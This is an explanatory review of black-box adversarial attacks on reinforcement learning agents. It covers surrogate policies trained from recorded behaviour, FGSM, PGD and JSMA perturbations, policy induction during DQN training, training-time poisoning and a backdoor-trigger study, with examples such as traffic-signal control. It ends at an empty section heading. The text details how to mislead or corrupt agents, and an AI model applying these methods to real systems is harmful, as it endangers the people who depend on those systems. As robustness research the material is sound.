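# Black-box attacks on reinforcement learning agents through surrogate policies learned from observed behavior

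## The setting: a victim agent, its recorded behavior and an attacker without its weights

A reinforcement learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Some attacks on such agents don't require access to the agent's weights, the numbers in its neural network that are set by training. The attacker records what the agent under attack, called the victim, sees and does, then trains a model on the recordings until it behaves in much the same way. This model is called the surrogate policy, or surrogate. The attacker uses it to find small input changes that lead to a different action, and then makes those changes to what the victim sees. This is a black-box attack. An attacker who can read the victim's weights mounts a white-box attack and doesn't need a surrogate.

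Work on the subject dates from early 2017, when *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017) and *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) reported that methods for fooling image classifiers also fool agents that play video games. The practical worry is about uses outside games. *The Faults in Our π∗s*, a survey by Behzadan and Munir (2018), lists driverless vehicles, algorithmic trading, smart grids and air traffic management among the areas where researchers were trying out reinforcement learning agents.

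### The victim

CartPole is a small simulated task that researchers often use for testing. A cart runs along a track with a pole hinged to its top. At every step the agent receives four numbers (the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity) and picks one of two actions, pushing the cart left or right. It earns one point for each step, and the episode ends when the pole tips too far, the cart leaves the track or time runs out.

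The four numbers are the agent's observation. In Atari games, the other common test, the observation is usually a stack of the last four screen images. An observation can differ from the true state of the environment. The pole has a real angle, but the agent acts on the angle it receives. Observation attacks change that received angle without touching the pole.

A policy is the rule that turns an observation into an action. A deterministic policy always chooses the same push for the same four numbers, while a stochastic policy assigns a probability to each push, such as 0.9 for right and 0.1 for left, and the program samples from them. The return is the total reward that the agent collects in an episode, which in CartPole is the number of steps the episode lasts. Training algorithms mostly use a discounted return, $R_t = \sum_{k} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$, where a factor γ slightly below 1 makes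 distant rewards count for less.

The action value Q(s,a) is the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. For the best possible policy, these values satisfy

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right],$$

where r is the immediate reward and s′ the state that follows. An agent that knows the values needs no further rule: it takes the action with the highest one.

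A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that estimates these values. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced the method on raw game pixels. For CartPole, the network has four inputs and two outputs, one value for each push. Training reduces the squared difference between the two sides of the equation above, and two techniques keep it stable, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains. The program stores past transitions (s, a, r, s′) in a replay buffer and trains on random draws from it, so that consecutive updates do not all come from the same few moments of play. It also computes the target value with an older, frozen copy of the network that it updates periodically. To make a trained DQN push the cart the wrong way, an attacker has to make the network assign the higher value to the wrong push.

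### Computing a perturbation

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to change a network's output. A budget, written ε, limits the size of the perturbation. It usually limits how much any single input number may change, but Huang and colleagues also tried budgets on the total change, which let the attacker alter a few pixels by a lot.

Why small changes should suffice is the subject of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Take a model whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs. If the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, all the small effects add up. With n inputs and an average weight size of m, the output moves by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs while each single change stays tiny. Neural networks, they argue, behave linearly enough for the same trick to work.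 Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here x is the input, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and J the loss, which measures how wrong the network's answer is. For each number in the input, the gradient gives the direction of change that increases the loss.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a linear surrogate for CartPole pushes right whenever 0.2 × position + 0.5 × velocity + 4 × angle + 1.5 × angular velocity is above zero. At the observation (0.1, −0.2, 0.03, 0.05) the sum is 0.115, so it pushes right. With a budget of 0.02, FGSM subtracts 0.02 from all four numbers. The sum falls by 0.02 × 6.2 = 0.124, to −0.009, and the surrogate pushes left. Shifting each number up or down by 0.02 at random would have the same result in 2 of the 16 possible combinations. On an Atari observation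 of four 84-by-84 images, which has 28,224 inputs, the effects of random shifts would mostly cancel out, while those of deliberate shifts would add up over about 7,000 times as many inputs as in CartPole. By this linear argument alone, CartPole is a poor environment for showing how much more a computed perturbation can do than a random one.

Real networks curve, and one straight step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, takes several smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

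$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x} J(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

The symbol Π stands for projection, which moves the result back to the nearest permitted point whenever a step leaves the set S of permitted changes. FGSM is the one-step case of PGD. PGD often starts from random points within the budget, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack.

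The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) tries to change few inputs. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) describe it in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. The attack computes how strongly each input pushes the network toward the attacker's chosen answer and away from the others, then alters the most influential inputs, in order, until the answer changes. On handwritten digits, it reached any chosen wrong answer in 97.10% of cases and changed 4.02% of the input features on average. In the CartPole example, JSMA would pick the pole's angle, which has the largest weight, and changing that one number by 0.03 would be enough.

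### Stand-ins for a hidden classifier

All three methods use gradients, and computing a gradient requires the weights of some network. To attack image classifiers whose weights they lacked, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, computed gradients on a network they trained themselves, which they called a substitute. Their target was a digit recognizer hosted by the company MetaMind, which returned only a label for each image. They collected 150 images, had MetaMind label them and trained a first substitute. Then they shifted each image slightly in a direction that affected the substitute's output strongly, had MetaMind label the shifted images, and trained again on both sets.

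After six rounds, the substitute classified 81.20% of test digits correctly, well below the 94.97% that MetaMind reported for its own model. But MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of the images that the researchers had perturbed using FGSM on the substitute. This effect, in which a perturbation computed on one model also changes another model's output, is called transfer. The perturbation could change each pixel's brightness by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a large budget, but people could still read the digits. In a second run, the researchers started from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad. That substitute classified only 67.00% of test digits correctly, but MetaMind's model still misclassified 78.72% of the images perturbed using it.

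So a mediocre copy was good enough. The choice of training inputs mattered more. When the team requested labels for random noise, the substitutes failed to learn. An attacker who only watches an agent cannot choose which inputs the agent receives.

### What changes when the target is an agent

FGSM needs a correct label y, such as the digit shown in an image. A CartPole observation has no such label, only actions that turn out better or worse some steps later. Huang and colleagues use the action that the attacked policy ranks highest as the label, which assumes that the policy is good at its task. For a DQN, they also convert the action values into probabilities, because the rule "take the larger value" has a gradient of zero almost everywhere.

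Observations also depend on each other. *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Inkawhich, Chen and Li, 2019) points out that a classifier learns from independent draws from a fixed dataset, whereas each new observation of an agent follows from the previous state and the action taken there. An attacker therefore learns less from a thousand consecutive CartPole steps than from a thousand unrelated ones. A victim that balances well also almost never shows what it does when the pole leans far over, which is the situation a successful attack will create. The attacker also can't change past observations. When the victim bases its decisions on several recent observations, as Atari agents do, *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information* (Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2019) allows the attacker to change only the newest.

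Success is also measured differently. A classifier fails if it misreads one stop sign, but an agent in CartPole can usually correct one wrong push with the next. Experimenters therefore report how far the return falls, typically averaged over about ten episodes. An attack may change many actions and barely lower the return, or change a few at the right moments and lower it drastically. In a white-box attack from 2017 that Behzadan and Munir summarize, perturbing 25% of the observations, chosen for their importance, did as much damage as perturbing all of them.

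### The attack in four steps

1. Record. The attacker collects trajectories, that is, sequences of observations and actions, sometimes with rewards.
2. Fit. The attacker trains the surrogate on them. The simplest way is behavior cloning, supervised learning with the victim's actions as labels. A common check is action agreement, the share of observations on which surrogate and victim choose the same action.
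3. Perturb the surrogate. For the current observation, the attacker uses FGSM, PGD or a similar method to find a change within the budget that alters the surrogate's action.
4. Deliver. The attacker feeds the changed observation to the victim. If the perturbation transfers, the victim acts wrongly, the environment moves on from its true state, and the attacker returns to step 3 with the next observation.

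In the last step, the attacker must alter the victim's input in real time, which takes more access than the term "black-box" suggests. Behzadan and Munir assume the attacker can either act faster than the victim samples its environment or delay the signal. Inkawhich and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that sends camera images over a wireless network to a server running the agent. An attacker who controls that link can read and change the images. The actions return over a separate channel, which may be encrypted, and the rewards may come from another source.

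### Four kinds of access under one name

Papers use "black-box" for attackers with very different resources, and these attackers cannot be ranked from weakest to strongest. Huang and colleagues give their attacker the victim's training environment but no recordings of the victim, while Zhao and colleagues give theirs recordings but no environment. This makes it hard to compare the drops in return from the two studies.

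An attacker who has only recordings of the victim's observations and actions can train a model to predict the victim's next action or next several actions. Papernot and colleagues in 2015 called this the "samples" setting, in which the attacker has some input-output pairs but cannot request more. They expected such pairs to be useful only in very large quantities. Inkawhich and colleagues tested the setting on four Atari games, against victims that they had first hardened with random noise so that noise alone would not explain a collapse in performance. Perturbations from a cloned policy did about as much harm as those from an agent trained in the victim's own environment. However, their training settings imply that the attacker recorded more than five million steps, if an "iteration" means one batch. They also tested an attacker who sees observations but not actions and can only train a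 model to predict the next screen. This generally worked less well, except in Breakout, where the agent's moves account for nearly all changes on the screen.

An attacker with a copy of the environment can train a complete agent on the same task by trial and error, as the victim was trained, without recordings of the victim. An attacker who also has recordings can train the surrogate in the copy while correcting it toward the victim's recorded behavior, and can test the perturbations there before using them. Huang and colleagues found that perturbations from a separately trained agent lowered the victim's return in most games, but lowered it less when the attacker did not know the victim's training algorithm. Inkawhich and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that the attacker has a copy of the environment, which seems right for a trading desk or a power grid, although an attacker can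 download a public game.

If the recordings include rewards, the attacker can estimate values as well as actions, either by learning a Q-function from the stored transitions or by training a network to predict the return from a given screen. Behzadan and Munir's 2017 attack on a DQN that is still learning relies on such estimates, and also assumes that the attacker knows the reward function, not just the observed rewards. Value estimates help the attacker time an attack because they show when a wrong action would greatly reduce the victim's return. Inkawhich and colleagues generally needed a larger perturbation budget to do the same damage with a return predictor than with a cloned policy. How much the rewards add depends on the task. In CartPole, every step earns the same reward, so an attacker who sees when episodes end learns almost nothing more from the rewards.

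An attacker who can query the victim live chooses an input and sees the answer, as Papernot and colleagues did with MetaMind. A surrogate trained this way can cover observations missing from the recordings, such as a pole leaning at ten degrees, and can concentrate on the region where the victim switches from one push to the other. The attacker may also skip the surrogate and estimate the victim's gradient from many slightly different queries. This is easy if the victim answers requests over an interface. If the victim is in operation, however, each query is a false observation that the victim acts on, so the cart moves and whoever is monitoring the system may notice.

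## Copying a DQN while it is still learning: the policy induction attack

In early 2017, Behzadan and Munir published the first attack on a reinforcement learning agent through a surrogate. They targeted a DQN during training and aimed to make it learn a policy that the attacker had chosen in advance. They called this policy induction. Most later surrogate attacks target agents that have finished training, so the weights stay fixed while the attacker studies the behavior. A DQN in training keeps changing its weights, so the attacker has to keep updating the surrogate too.

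The attacker in Behzadan and Munir's threat model knows the format of the victim's inputs, its reward function and roughly how often it refreshes its target network, the frozen copy that supplies the target values in DQN training. The attacker doesn't know the weights or the exact architecture, though they point out that the architecture can be partly guessed, since an agent that receives images probably has a convolutional network. If the reward function is secret, they suggest using inverse reinforcement learning to estimate it from the victim's behavior, but they didn't try this. The attacker can change the pixels of a video game before they reach the victim, but not the score. Outside games, Behzadan and Munir imagine someone rearranging objects or lighting up particular spots with a laser pointer.

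### The two phases

In the first phase, before the victim starts, the attacker trains a DQN on the victim's task but with a different reward. In a game, this reward can be the negated score, which trains the agent to lose. The attacker uses this agent's policy, the adversarial policy, to choose the action it wants the victim to take in each situation. The attacker also sets up the surrogate, which Behzadan and Munir call the replica. Like the victim, it consists of a Q-network and a target network, and it starts with random weights.

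The second phase runs alongside the victim's training. At each step, the attacker does the following:

1. Observe the victim's current state, its action, the reward and the next state, which the victim has not yet seen.
2. Look up the action that the adversarial policy would take in the next state.
3. Compute a small perturbation of the next state that makes the replica's target network give this action the highest value.
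4. Train the replica on the transition, with the perturbed state in place of the true one.
5. Reveal the perturbed state to the victim.

If the episode ends at that step, the attacker does not alter the last state. The attacker also copies the replica's Q-network weights into the replica's target network at the regular intervals the victim appears to use. The published pseudocode omits the discount factor from step 4 and adds the perturbation twice, both of which look like slips.

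The attacker adjusts the replica's output for the action the victim took, using the reward and the next state. Unlike behavior cloning, this doesn't directly train the replica to choose the victim's actions. The attacker assumes that two DQNs trained on the same experience will learn similar values and therefore make similar choices. Early in training, this probably works better than cloning, because a new DQN acts mostly at random and a clone would be learning noise. Behzadan and Munir don't report how often the replica and the victim chose the same action, so how closely they matched is unknown.

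### How a false observation corrupts the learning

For each stored transition, the victim moves its estimate Q(s,a) toward a target value. Under attack, the target is

$$y_t = r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}(s_{t+1} + \delta_{t+1}, a'; \theta^-),$$

where $\hat{Q}$ is the victim's target network, θ⁻ its weights and δ the perturbation. The reward is genuine, but the victim computes the second term from a state that never occurred.

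In an invented example from Pong, γ = 0.99 and the reward is zero. The target network assigns the true next state values of 0.50 for "up", 0.30 for "stand" and 0.10 for "down", so the target for the victim's last action is 0.495. The attacker wants the victim to choose "down" and finds a perturbation that changes the three values to 0.20, 0.15 and 0.25. The target drops to about 0.248, and the victim lowers its value estimate for an action that did it no harm. Each estimate feeds into the target for the step before it, so the error can spread backward through the game.

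Behzadan and Munir argue that this kind of training moves the victim toward the attacker's chosen action. The formula only partly supports this claim, because it includes the highest value in the next state but not which action has that value. A different perturbation might make "down" the top action by raising its value to 0.70. The target would then rise to 0.693, and the victim would raise its estimate of the value of its last action. The attacker controls which action ranks first but has much less control over whether the error is positive or negative.

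The attack can also affect training more directly, through the victim's behavior. The victim acts on the false observation, and if the perturbation transfers, it makes the paddle move that the adversarial policy would choose. The replay buffer then fills with badly played games. Behzadan and Munir expect the attack to become more effective as the share of random actions falls, because a perturbation can't steer an action that the victim draws at random. But the rewards in the buffer are still correct, so a victim that moves down on a false screen and loses receives the −1 and can learn from it.

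Later experiments suggest that the victim does learn to adapt if the attacker leaves enough observations unperturbed. In *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) perturbed each observation with a fixed probability while DQNs trained on Breakout and Pong. They used the victims' own weights, so the attack didn't rely on transfer. When they perturbed 20% or 40% of the observations, the victims' scores fell and then recovered. At 80% and 100%, the scores didn't recover before the experiment ended. Their explanation is that the victim can adapt only once perturbed observations make up a large enough part of its replay buffer. The agents that recovered also held up better against attacks after training, so an attacker who perturbs too few frames may make the victim more robust.

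### Three tests on Pong

The evidence in the original paper comes from one game, a version of Pong with three actions (up, down and stand) and a fairly weak computer opponent. The victim received four stacked 80-by-80-pixel grayscale frames as input and earned +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Without an attack, it needed about 1.5 million steps, or 16 hours on a rented server, to win 51% of the time. After two weeks of training, it won more than 80%. A victim that wins 51% of the time is barely better than its opponent, so a weak attack may be enough to make it lose.

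Behzadan and Munir first ran a white-box test of whether small perturbations could fool a DQN. They saved the victim's target network at regular intervals during training, drew 100 observations from its replay buffer and tried to make the network choose a random action other than the best one. JSMA succeeded every time. The success rate of FGSM fell by about one percentage point for every 100,000 further observations, or some 15 points over a normal training run if the trend held. They fixed the limit on the FGSM perturbation but didn't report its value, so it's hard to judge how visible the changes were.

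To test transfer, Behzadan and Munir trained another Q-network with a similar architecture on the same replay buffer and gave it the perturbed observations from the first test. More than 70% of the perturbations also affected this second network. The result isn't trivial, because the two networks had different random starting weights, but the similar architecture and shared training data were close to ideal for an attacker. The paper doesn't say whether the second network chose the same wrong action as the first or just a different action from before. Policy induction needs a particular action, and with three available, a perturbation can easily stop the victim from choosing the right one without making it choose the one the attacker wants.

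The third test was the attack itself. The adversarial policy came from a DQN trained to lose, the replica was a second DQN trained on the victim's observations, and JSMA generated the perturbations at every step. The victim's reward quickly fell below that of a DQN trained without interference, and the victim kept losing until the experiment ended.

Behzadan and Munir have since described this result in stronger terms. In their 2018 survey, they write that the attacker brought the victim to an always-losing policy in almost as many training steps as a DQN normally needs to reach its best performance. In *Models and Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Complex Adaptive Systems* (2017), they report that the two reward curves separate at 12 epochs, without defining an epoch, and take 1/12, or 0.083, as a measure of the victim's vulnerability. The original paper contains neither number, only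 the curves and a short description.

The curves show that the attack kept a Pong agent from winning, but not that the agent had learned a losing policy. The attacker perturbed every observation, so a low score could mean either that training had produced bad weights or that reasonable weights were receiving perturbed screens. Stopping the attack and letting the victim play on clean screens would have separated these explanations, but the paper reports no such test. It also doesn't compare the attack with random noise of the same size, so the replica's contribution is unclear. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) made that comparison on a trained agent and found that FGSM worked at much lower perturbation levels than noise, but this is weak evidence about perturbations that have to transfer from a replica.

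The attack is also hard to deliver. The perturbation covered all four frames in the stack, and if the stack moves forward one frame at a time, three of them are already in the victim's memory. The victim's screen refreshed eight times a second, which leaves 125 milliseconds to compute a perturbation, but Behzadan and Munir had modified the game to allow for delays while the DQN trained.

### Did the attacker see the victim's weights?

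Zhao and colleagues give conflicting accounts of what Behzadan and Munir's attacker could access. In their review of earlier work, they write that the attacker could periodically sample the victim's parameters and architecture, which would mean the attack was not black-box. But in a table comparing threat models, they list the attacker as having neither the weights nor the network structure.

The 2017 paper supports the table. Behzadan and Munir sampled the victim's networks at regular intervals only in the first test, to find out whether a DQN could be fooled. In the attack itself, they computed the perturbations on the replica, which learned from the victim's observations. The mix-up is understandable because all three tests appear under one heading and the second builds on networks sampled in the first.

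The sources are inconsistent about whether the attacker knows the victim's architecture. The 2017 threat model rules out knowledge of the exact architecture. In the survey, Behzadan and Munir first write that the attacker knows the architecture and later, in the same account, that the attacker doesn't. The experiments never tested an attacker who guessed the architecture wrong. The second network in the transfer test had a similar architecture to the victim's, and the paper describes no mismatch between the victim and the replica in the attack.

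The attacker also needed a copy of the game and the reward function to train the adversarial policy, and had to know that the victim was a DQN to build the replica. It saw every transition from the beginning of training. An attacker who started watching halfway through training would have to train the replica on a later and narrower set of experiences, and Behzadan and Munir didn't test whether that works.

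### Later attacks on learning agents

Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *Mitigation of Policy Manipulation Attacks on Deep Q-Networks with Parameter-Space Noise*, repeated the attack on three Atari games, this time using FGSM and changing each pixel by at most 1/255. Ordinary DQNs performed worse in all three. This extends the result beyond Pong and gives the size of the perturbation, which the earlier work did not. However, the attack started only once the victim's action values were beginning to converge, so it disrupted a nearly trained agent rather than steering one from the start. This experiment also did not compare the attack with random noise.

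Unlike a DQN, many agents use policy gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (Sun, Huo and Huang, 2020) builds a training-time surrogate for these agents. The attacker intercepts each batch of trajectories before the victim learns from it. The surrogate starts as the attacker's current estimate of the victim's policy, and the attacker applies the victim's learning rule to it separately with the clean batch and with a poisoned one. The attacker uses the difference between the two resulting policies to estimate how much damage the poison would do. Because the attacker can poison only a limited number of batches, it poisons those where the estimated damage is among the largest seen so far. It then updates the surrogate in the way it expects the victim to update.

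This surrogate also repeats the victim's training instead of imitating its actions, and the attacker has to know which learning algorithm the victim uses. Sun and colleagues tested four algorithms on five simulated tasks, including CartPole, and averaged the results over ten random seeds. The black-box version reduced the victims' rewards, but by less than the white-box version. They compared their method with random poisoning only in the white-box tests, where random poisoning often had little effect and sometimes helped the victim learn.

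Sun and colleagues also adapted the 2017 attack to policy gradient agents, using FGSM for the perturbations. They tried to make the victims always go right in CartPole and in a moon-landing simulation, but the attack failed in most cases. They attributed this to the randomness of the victims' policies. A DQN takes its top choice whenever it isn't exploring, so making an action the top choice is usually enough. With a policy gradient agent, FGSM might make going right the top choice by raising its probability to 0.51, but the victim would still do something else 49% of the time.

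Their other objection, which is only half fair, is that the 2017 attack treats actions like the labels of a classifier and doesn't account for later consequences. An action that looks bad now may lead the victim to a larger reward later. But the adversarial policy is itself a DQN trained on discounted future rewards, so the attacker does plan ahead within the game. The attacker doesn't plan for how each perturbation affects the victim's later training. Sun and colleagues also simplify this problem, by optimizing only for the next update.

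Foley, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) report the clearest failure in *Execute Order 66*. They wanted an agent that plays normally until it reaches one particular state and then takes an action the attacker chose. They perturbed training observations so that the victim's ordinary learning updates would also teach it that action. This worked well when they had access to the victim's weights. In the Atari game Seaquest, they altered 25% of the training observations by up to 8 levels on a 255-level color scale, and the victims then took the chosen action in the chosen state with an average probability of 66% to 93%, depending on the action.

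Foley and colleagues then computed the perturbations on a separate agent and tried again in Breakout. They poisoned all of the training data, with the same limit of 8 levels, and tried to induce each of the four possible actions. The victim took the chosen action 0% of the time for each. They suspect the attack failed because the two agents were at different stages of training or had different starting weights, and they suggest computing the perturbations on a group of agents.

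The replica in the 2017 attack also had different starting weights from the victim, but it learned from the victim's experience as the victim gathered it, which should have kept the two at a similar stage of training. The 2017 attack also had an easier task, because a perturbation only has to shift the network's output to change an action. Foley and colleagues needed the perturbation to shift the update to the victim's weights in a particular direction, which probably depends more on the values of those weights. Their result therefore doesn't contradict the Pong experiment, but it suggests that making a victim learn something specific is much harder than making it play badly.

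Other black-box attacks on learning agents change the actions or rewards instead of the observations. In *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the attacker intercepts and replaces the victim's actions, knowing only the states, actions and rewards that pass between the victim and its environment. Xu and Singh (2023), in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, alter the rewards and report that they could lead victims to a variety of chosen policies. Unlike the attacks by Behzadan and Munir and by Sun and colleagues, theirs doesn't require knowledge of the victim's learning algorithm.

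## Learning the victim's action values from recorded transitions

In the policy induction attack, the attacker trained a replica while the victim was still learning. Against a victim that has finished training, the attacker may have only recordings of its behavior, and the simplest way to use them is behavior cloning. For N recorded pairs of observations and actions, the attacker trains a policy π to minimize the cross-entropy loss, which the survey *Imitation Learning* (2021) writes as

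$$L(\pi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log \pi(a_k \mid s_k).$$

The loss is small when π gives a high probability to the actions the victim took. If a clone gives the recorded push in CartPole a probability of 0.9, that pair adds 0.105 to the sum, compared with 0.693 if the probability is 0.5.

### What a clone leaves out

A clone predicts the victim's likely action but not how much worse the alternatives are. Suppose a DQN playing CartPole assigns "right" a value of 90.1 and "left" 90.0 while the pole is upright. When the pole is about to fall to the right, it assigns "right" 85 and "left" 9. Pushing left would lose the game only in the second case, but the DQN pushes right in both, so the recordings contain the same label for both observations, and a good clone may give "right" a probability of 0.99 each time.

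Cloning the victim's policy requires little access. *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman, 2026) describes an attack on an agent that controls the lights at a simulated intersection in Cologne. The attacker recorded the queues and waiting times on one of the four approach roads and which of eight light settings the agent chose, but no rewards. After two episodes of recordings, the clone predicted the setting correctly about 79% of the time, compared with 99% for a clone with data from all four roads. To cause delays, the attacker reported nonexistent vehicles that made the clone's preferred setting less likely. The clone did not estimate how much delay the new setting would cause.

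A clone can sometimes help an attacker decide when to perturb the victim's observations. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) perturbed an observation only if the gap between the victim's most and least preferred actions was above a threshold. They measured the gap in action probabilities, which for a DQN they computed from the action values. In five Atari games, this rule needed only about a quarter as many perturbations as attacking at every step. They read the preferences from the victim's own network, but a clone could estimate them for a victim that samples its actions, because the recordings show how often it chooses each action in similar situations. If a DQN always takes its top action, the recordings don't show how close the second choice was.

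Clones also become unreliable outside the situations in the recordings. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that a cloned policy can have a low error on the expert's states but a large error when it runs on its own, because its actions lead to different states. A successful attack also leads to states that are missing from the recordings.

### Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations

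In *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) introduced DQfD, which learns action values from recordings. They had in mind tasks such as running a data center, where an operator has logs from an earlier controller but no accurate simulator. A new agent could learn from the logs first and then improve while controlling the real system. In *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, Behzadan and Hsu (2019) used DQfD for an attack, replacing the logs with recordings of the victim.

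Ordinary Q-learning doesn't work well on such recordings. The victim may never have tried some of the actions in a state, so the network's values for them are more or less arbitrary. If one of these values is the highest, it enters the target for the previous step, and the error spreads backward as in the policy induction attack. DQfD addresses this with a loss made up of four parts:

$$J = J_{DQ} + \lambda_1 J_n + \lambda_2 J_E + \lambda_3 J_{L2}.$$

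Each λ sets how much its part counts. The first part, $J_{DQ}$, is the squared error of a DQN with one change, called double Q-learning: the current network picks the best next action, and the frozen copy supplies its value, which reduces overestimation. The second, $J_n$, uses the rewards of the next ten steps instead of one, so that information about later rewards reaches earlier steps sooner. $J_{L2}$ penalizes large weights to keep the network from memorizing a small set of recordings. The remaining part, $J_E$, is the large-margin loss, which makes the surrogate imitate the victim:

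$$J_E(Q) = \max_{a}\left[Q(s,a) + l(a_E,a)\right] - Q(s,a_E).$$

Here $a_E$ is the recorded action, and the margin $l(a_E,a)$ is zero for that action and positive for all others. Behzadan and Hsu set the positive value to 0.8.

Suppose the victim pushed right, and the surrogate values "left" at 50.6 and "right" at 50.2. Adding the margin of 0.8 to "left" gives 51.4, so the loss is 51.4 − 50.2 = 1.2. If the values are 50.2 for "left" and 50.7 for "right", the surrogate already agrees with the victim, but the loss is still 0.3 because the gap is smaller than the margin. The loss is zero at 50.2 and 51.0, and also at 9 and 51. The large-margin loss therefore pushes the untried action's value at least 0.8 below the recorded action's, but doesn't determine how much lower it should be. Used alone, it is another way to train a classifier, and *Scaling Imitation Learning in Minecraft* (2020) compares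 it with cross-entropy on that basis.

The other information has to come from rewards, and recordings of a good CartPole player contain very little of it. With γ = 0.99, keeping the pole up indefinitely gives a discounted return of 100, while letting it fall after nine more steps gives about 9. If the victim always reaches the 500-step limit, the recordings have no examples of the second outcome.

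The attacker can get such examples from the second phase of DQfD, in which the surrogate acts in the attacker's copy of the environment and learns how much reward it loses when the pole falls. Its own attempts go into the same replay buffer as the recordings. Newer attempts eventually overwrite older ones, but the recordings stay permanently. The large-margin loss applies only to the recordings, so the surrogate learns from the rewards on its own attempts.

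The second phase can also make the surrogate less faithful to the victim. Hester and colleagues trained an agent on recordings of a human playing 42 Atari games, with between 5,574 and 75,472 transitions per game, and in 14 games the agent eventually outscored the best recorded episode. That was their goal, but an attacker wants a copy of the victim, including its weaknesses. When the pole leans at ten degrees, the surrogate learns what a good player should do, which matches the victim's action only if the victim also plays well in that situation.

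### Learning when to perturb

Behzadan and Hsu attacked a DQN and two policy gradient agents on CartPole, one trained with advantage actor-critic (A2C) and the other with PPO2, an implementation of proximal policy optimization. They recorded sets of 5,000, 2,500 and 1,000 transitions from each agent, equivalent to ten, five and two full-length episodes, and trained a surrogate on each set. They pretrained each surrogate on its recordings for 5,000 steps. For the surrogates with 5,000 recorded transitions, the paper shows the first 100,000 training steps, which Behzadan and Hsu note were too few to reach optimal play.

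In this setup, the attacker has a replica of the environment and perfectly observes the victim's observations, actions and rewards. It can change what the victim observes but not the rewards the victim receives.

In the first experiment, a second agent, the adversary, learns when to perturb the victim's observations. At every step, the adversary, a DQN, either leaves the observation alone or makes the victim take the action with the lowest value according to the surrogate. It loses one point for each perturbation and earns 500 minus the victim's score at the end of the episode. Behzadan and Hsu did not compute the perturbations in this experiment but assumed that every one would succeed, so the adversary in effect chose the victim's action whenever it intervened.

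Behzadan and Hsu had developed this training scheme in *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness* (2019), where the adversary used the victims' own action values, or values computed from the victims' internal estimates. The table compares those white-box results with the surrogate results. It shows the average regret (the return the victim lost), followed by the average number of perturbations per episode.

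| Victim | White-box | 5,000 transitions | 2,500 transitions | 1,000 transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 491.15 / 6.95 | 490.73 / 7.12 | 488.12 / 8.09 | 486.37 / 10.55 |
| A2C | 488.16 / 8.71 | 490.88 / 8.48 | 487.64 / 8.73 | 487.21 / 6.23 |
| PPO2 | 490.47 / 7.72 | 490.23 / 8.73 | 487.23 / 7.76 | 477.61 / 7.31 |

Even with 1,000 transitions, the adversary reduced each victim's return by more than 95%. Behzadan and Hsu conclude that attacks become less efficient with fewer recordings. Regret falls for all three victims, but only the DQN also required more perturbations. For A2C, subtracting the perturbations from the regret gives 482.4 points with 5,000 transitions, 478.9 with 2,500 and 481.0 with 1,000, compared with 479.5 in the white-box test, which used the victim's own value estimates. Two of the three surrogates did better than the white-box test, which suggests that differences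 of a few points are mostly chance. The table includes no measure of variation between training runs.

The experiment also tests timing less than it seems to. The DQN victim's regret of 490.73 means that it lasted about nine steps out of 500. The adversary perturbed seven of those steps, so it had learned to interfere almost constantly until the pole fell. In their benchmarking work, Behzadan and Hsu found that most perturbations came in the first steps of an episode. They present this as contradicting Lin and colleagues, to whom they attribute the view that perturbations near the end do the most damage. But the episodes ended so soon that the adversary had only early steps to perturb.

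A tighter limit on the number of perturbations would make timing matter more. In the white-box tests, Behzadan and Hsu also trained adversaries limited to five perturbations, and the regret during training was 462.5 for DQN, 268.2 for PPO2 and 224 for A2C. They didn't repeat this with the surrogates.

The surrogate's action values were also of little use because CartPole has only two actions, so the worst action is the one the victim doesn't prefer. In the benchmarking scheme, the adversary's input includes the victim's intended action, so it could choose the opposite push without any surrogate. In a game with many actions, the attacker would need the values to distinguish a poor action from a disastrous one.

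It is also unclear how much access to the victim the attacker needed. The published procedure replaces the victim's action values with the surrogate's, but still runs the victim's policy while the adversary trains. If Behzadan and Hsu followed it exactly, the attacker had a working copy of the victim to train against for up to 100,000 steps under their settings. An attacker limited to recordings would have to train the adversary against the surrogate instead.

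### Testing the perturbations on the victim

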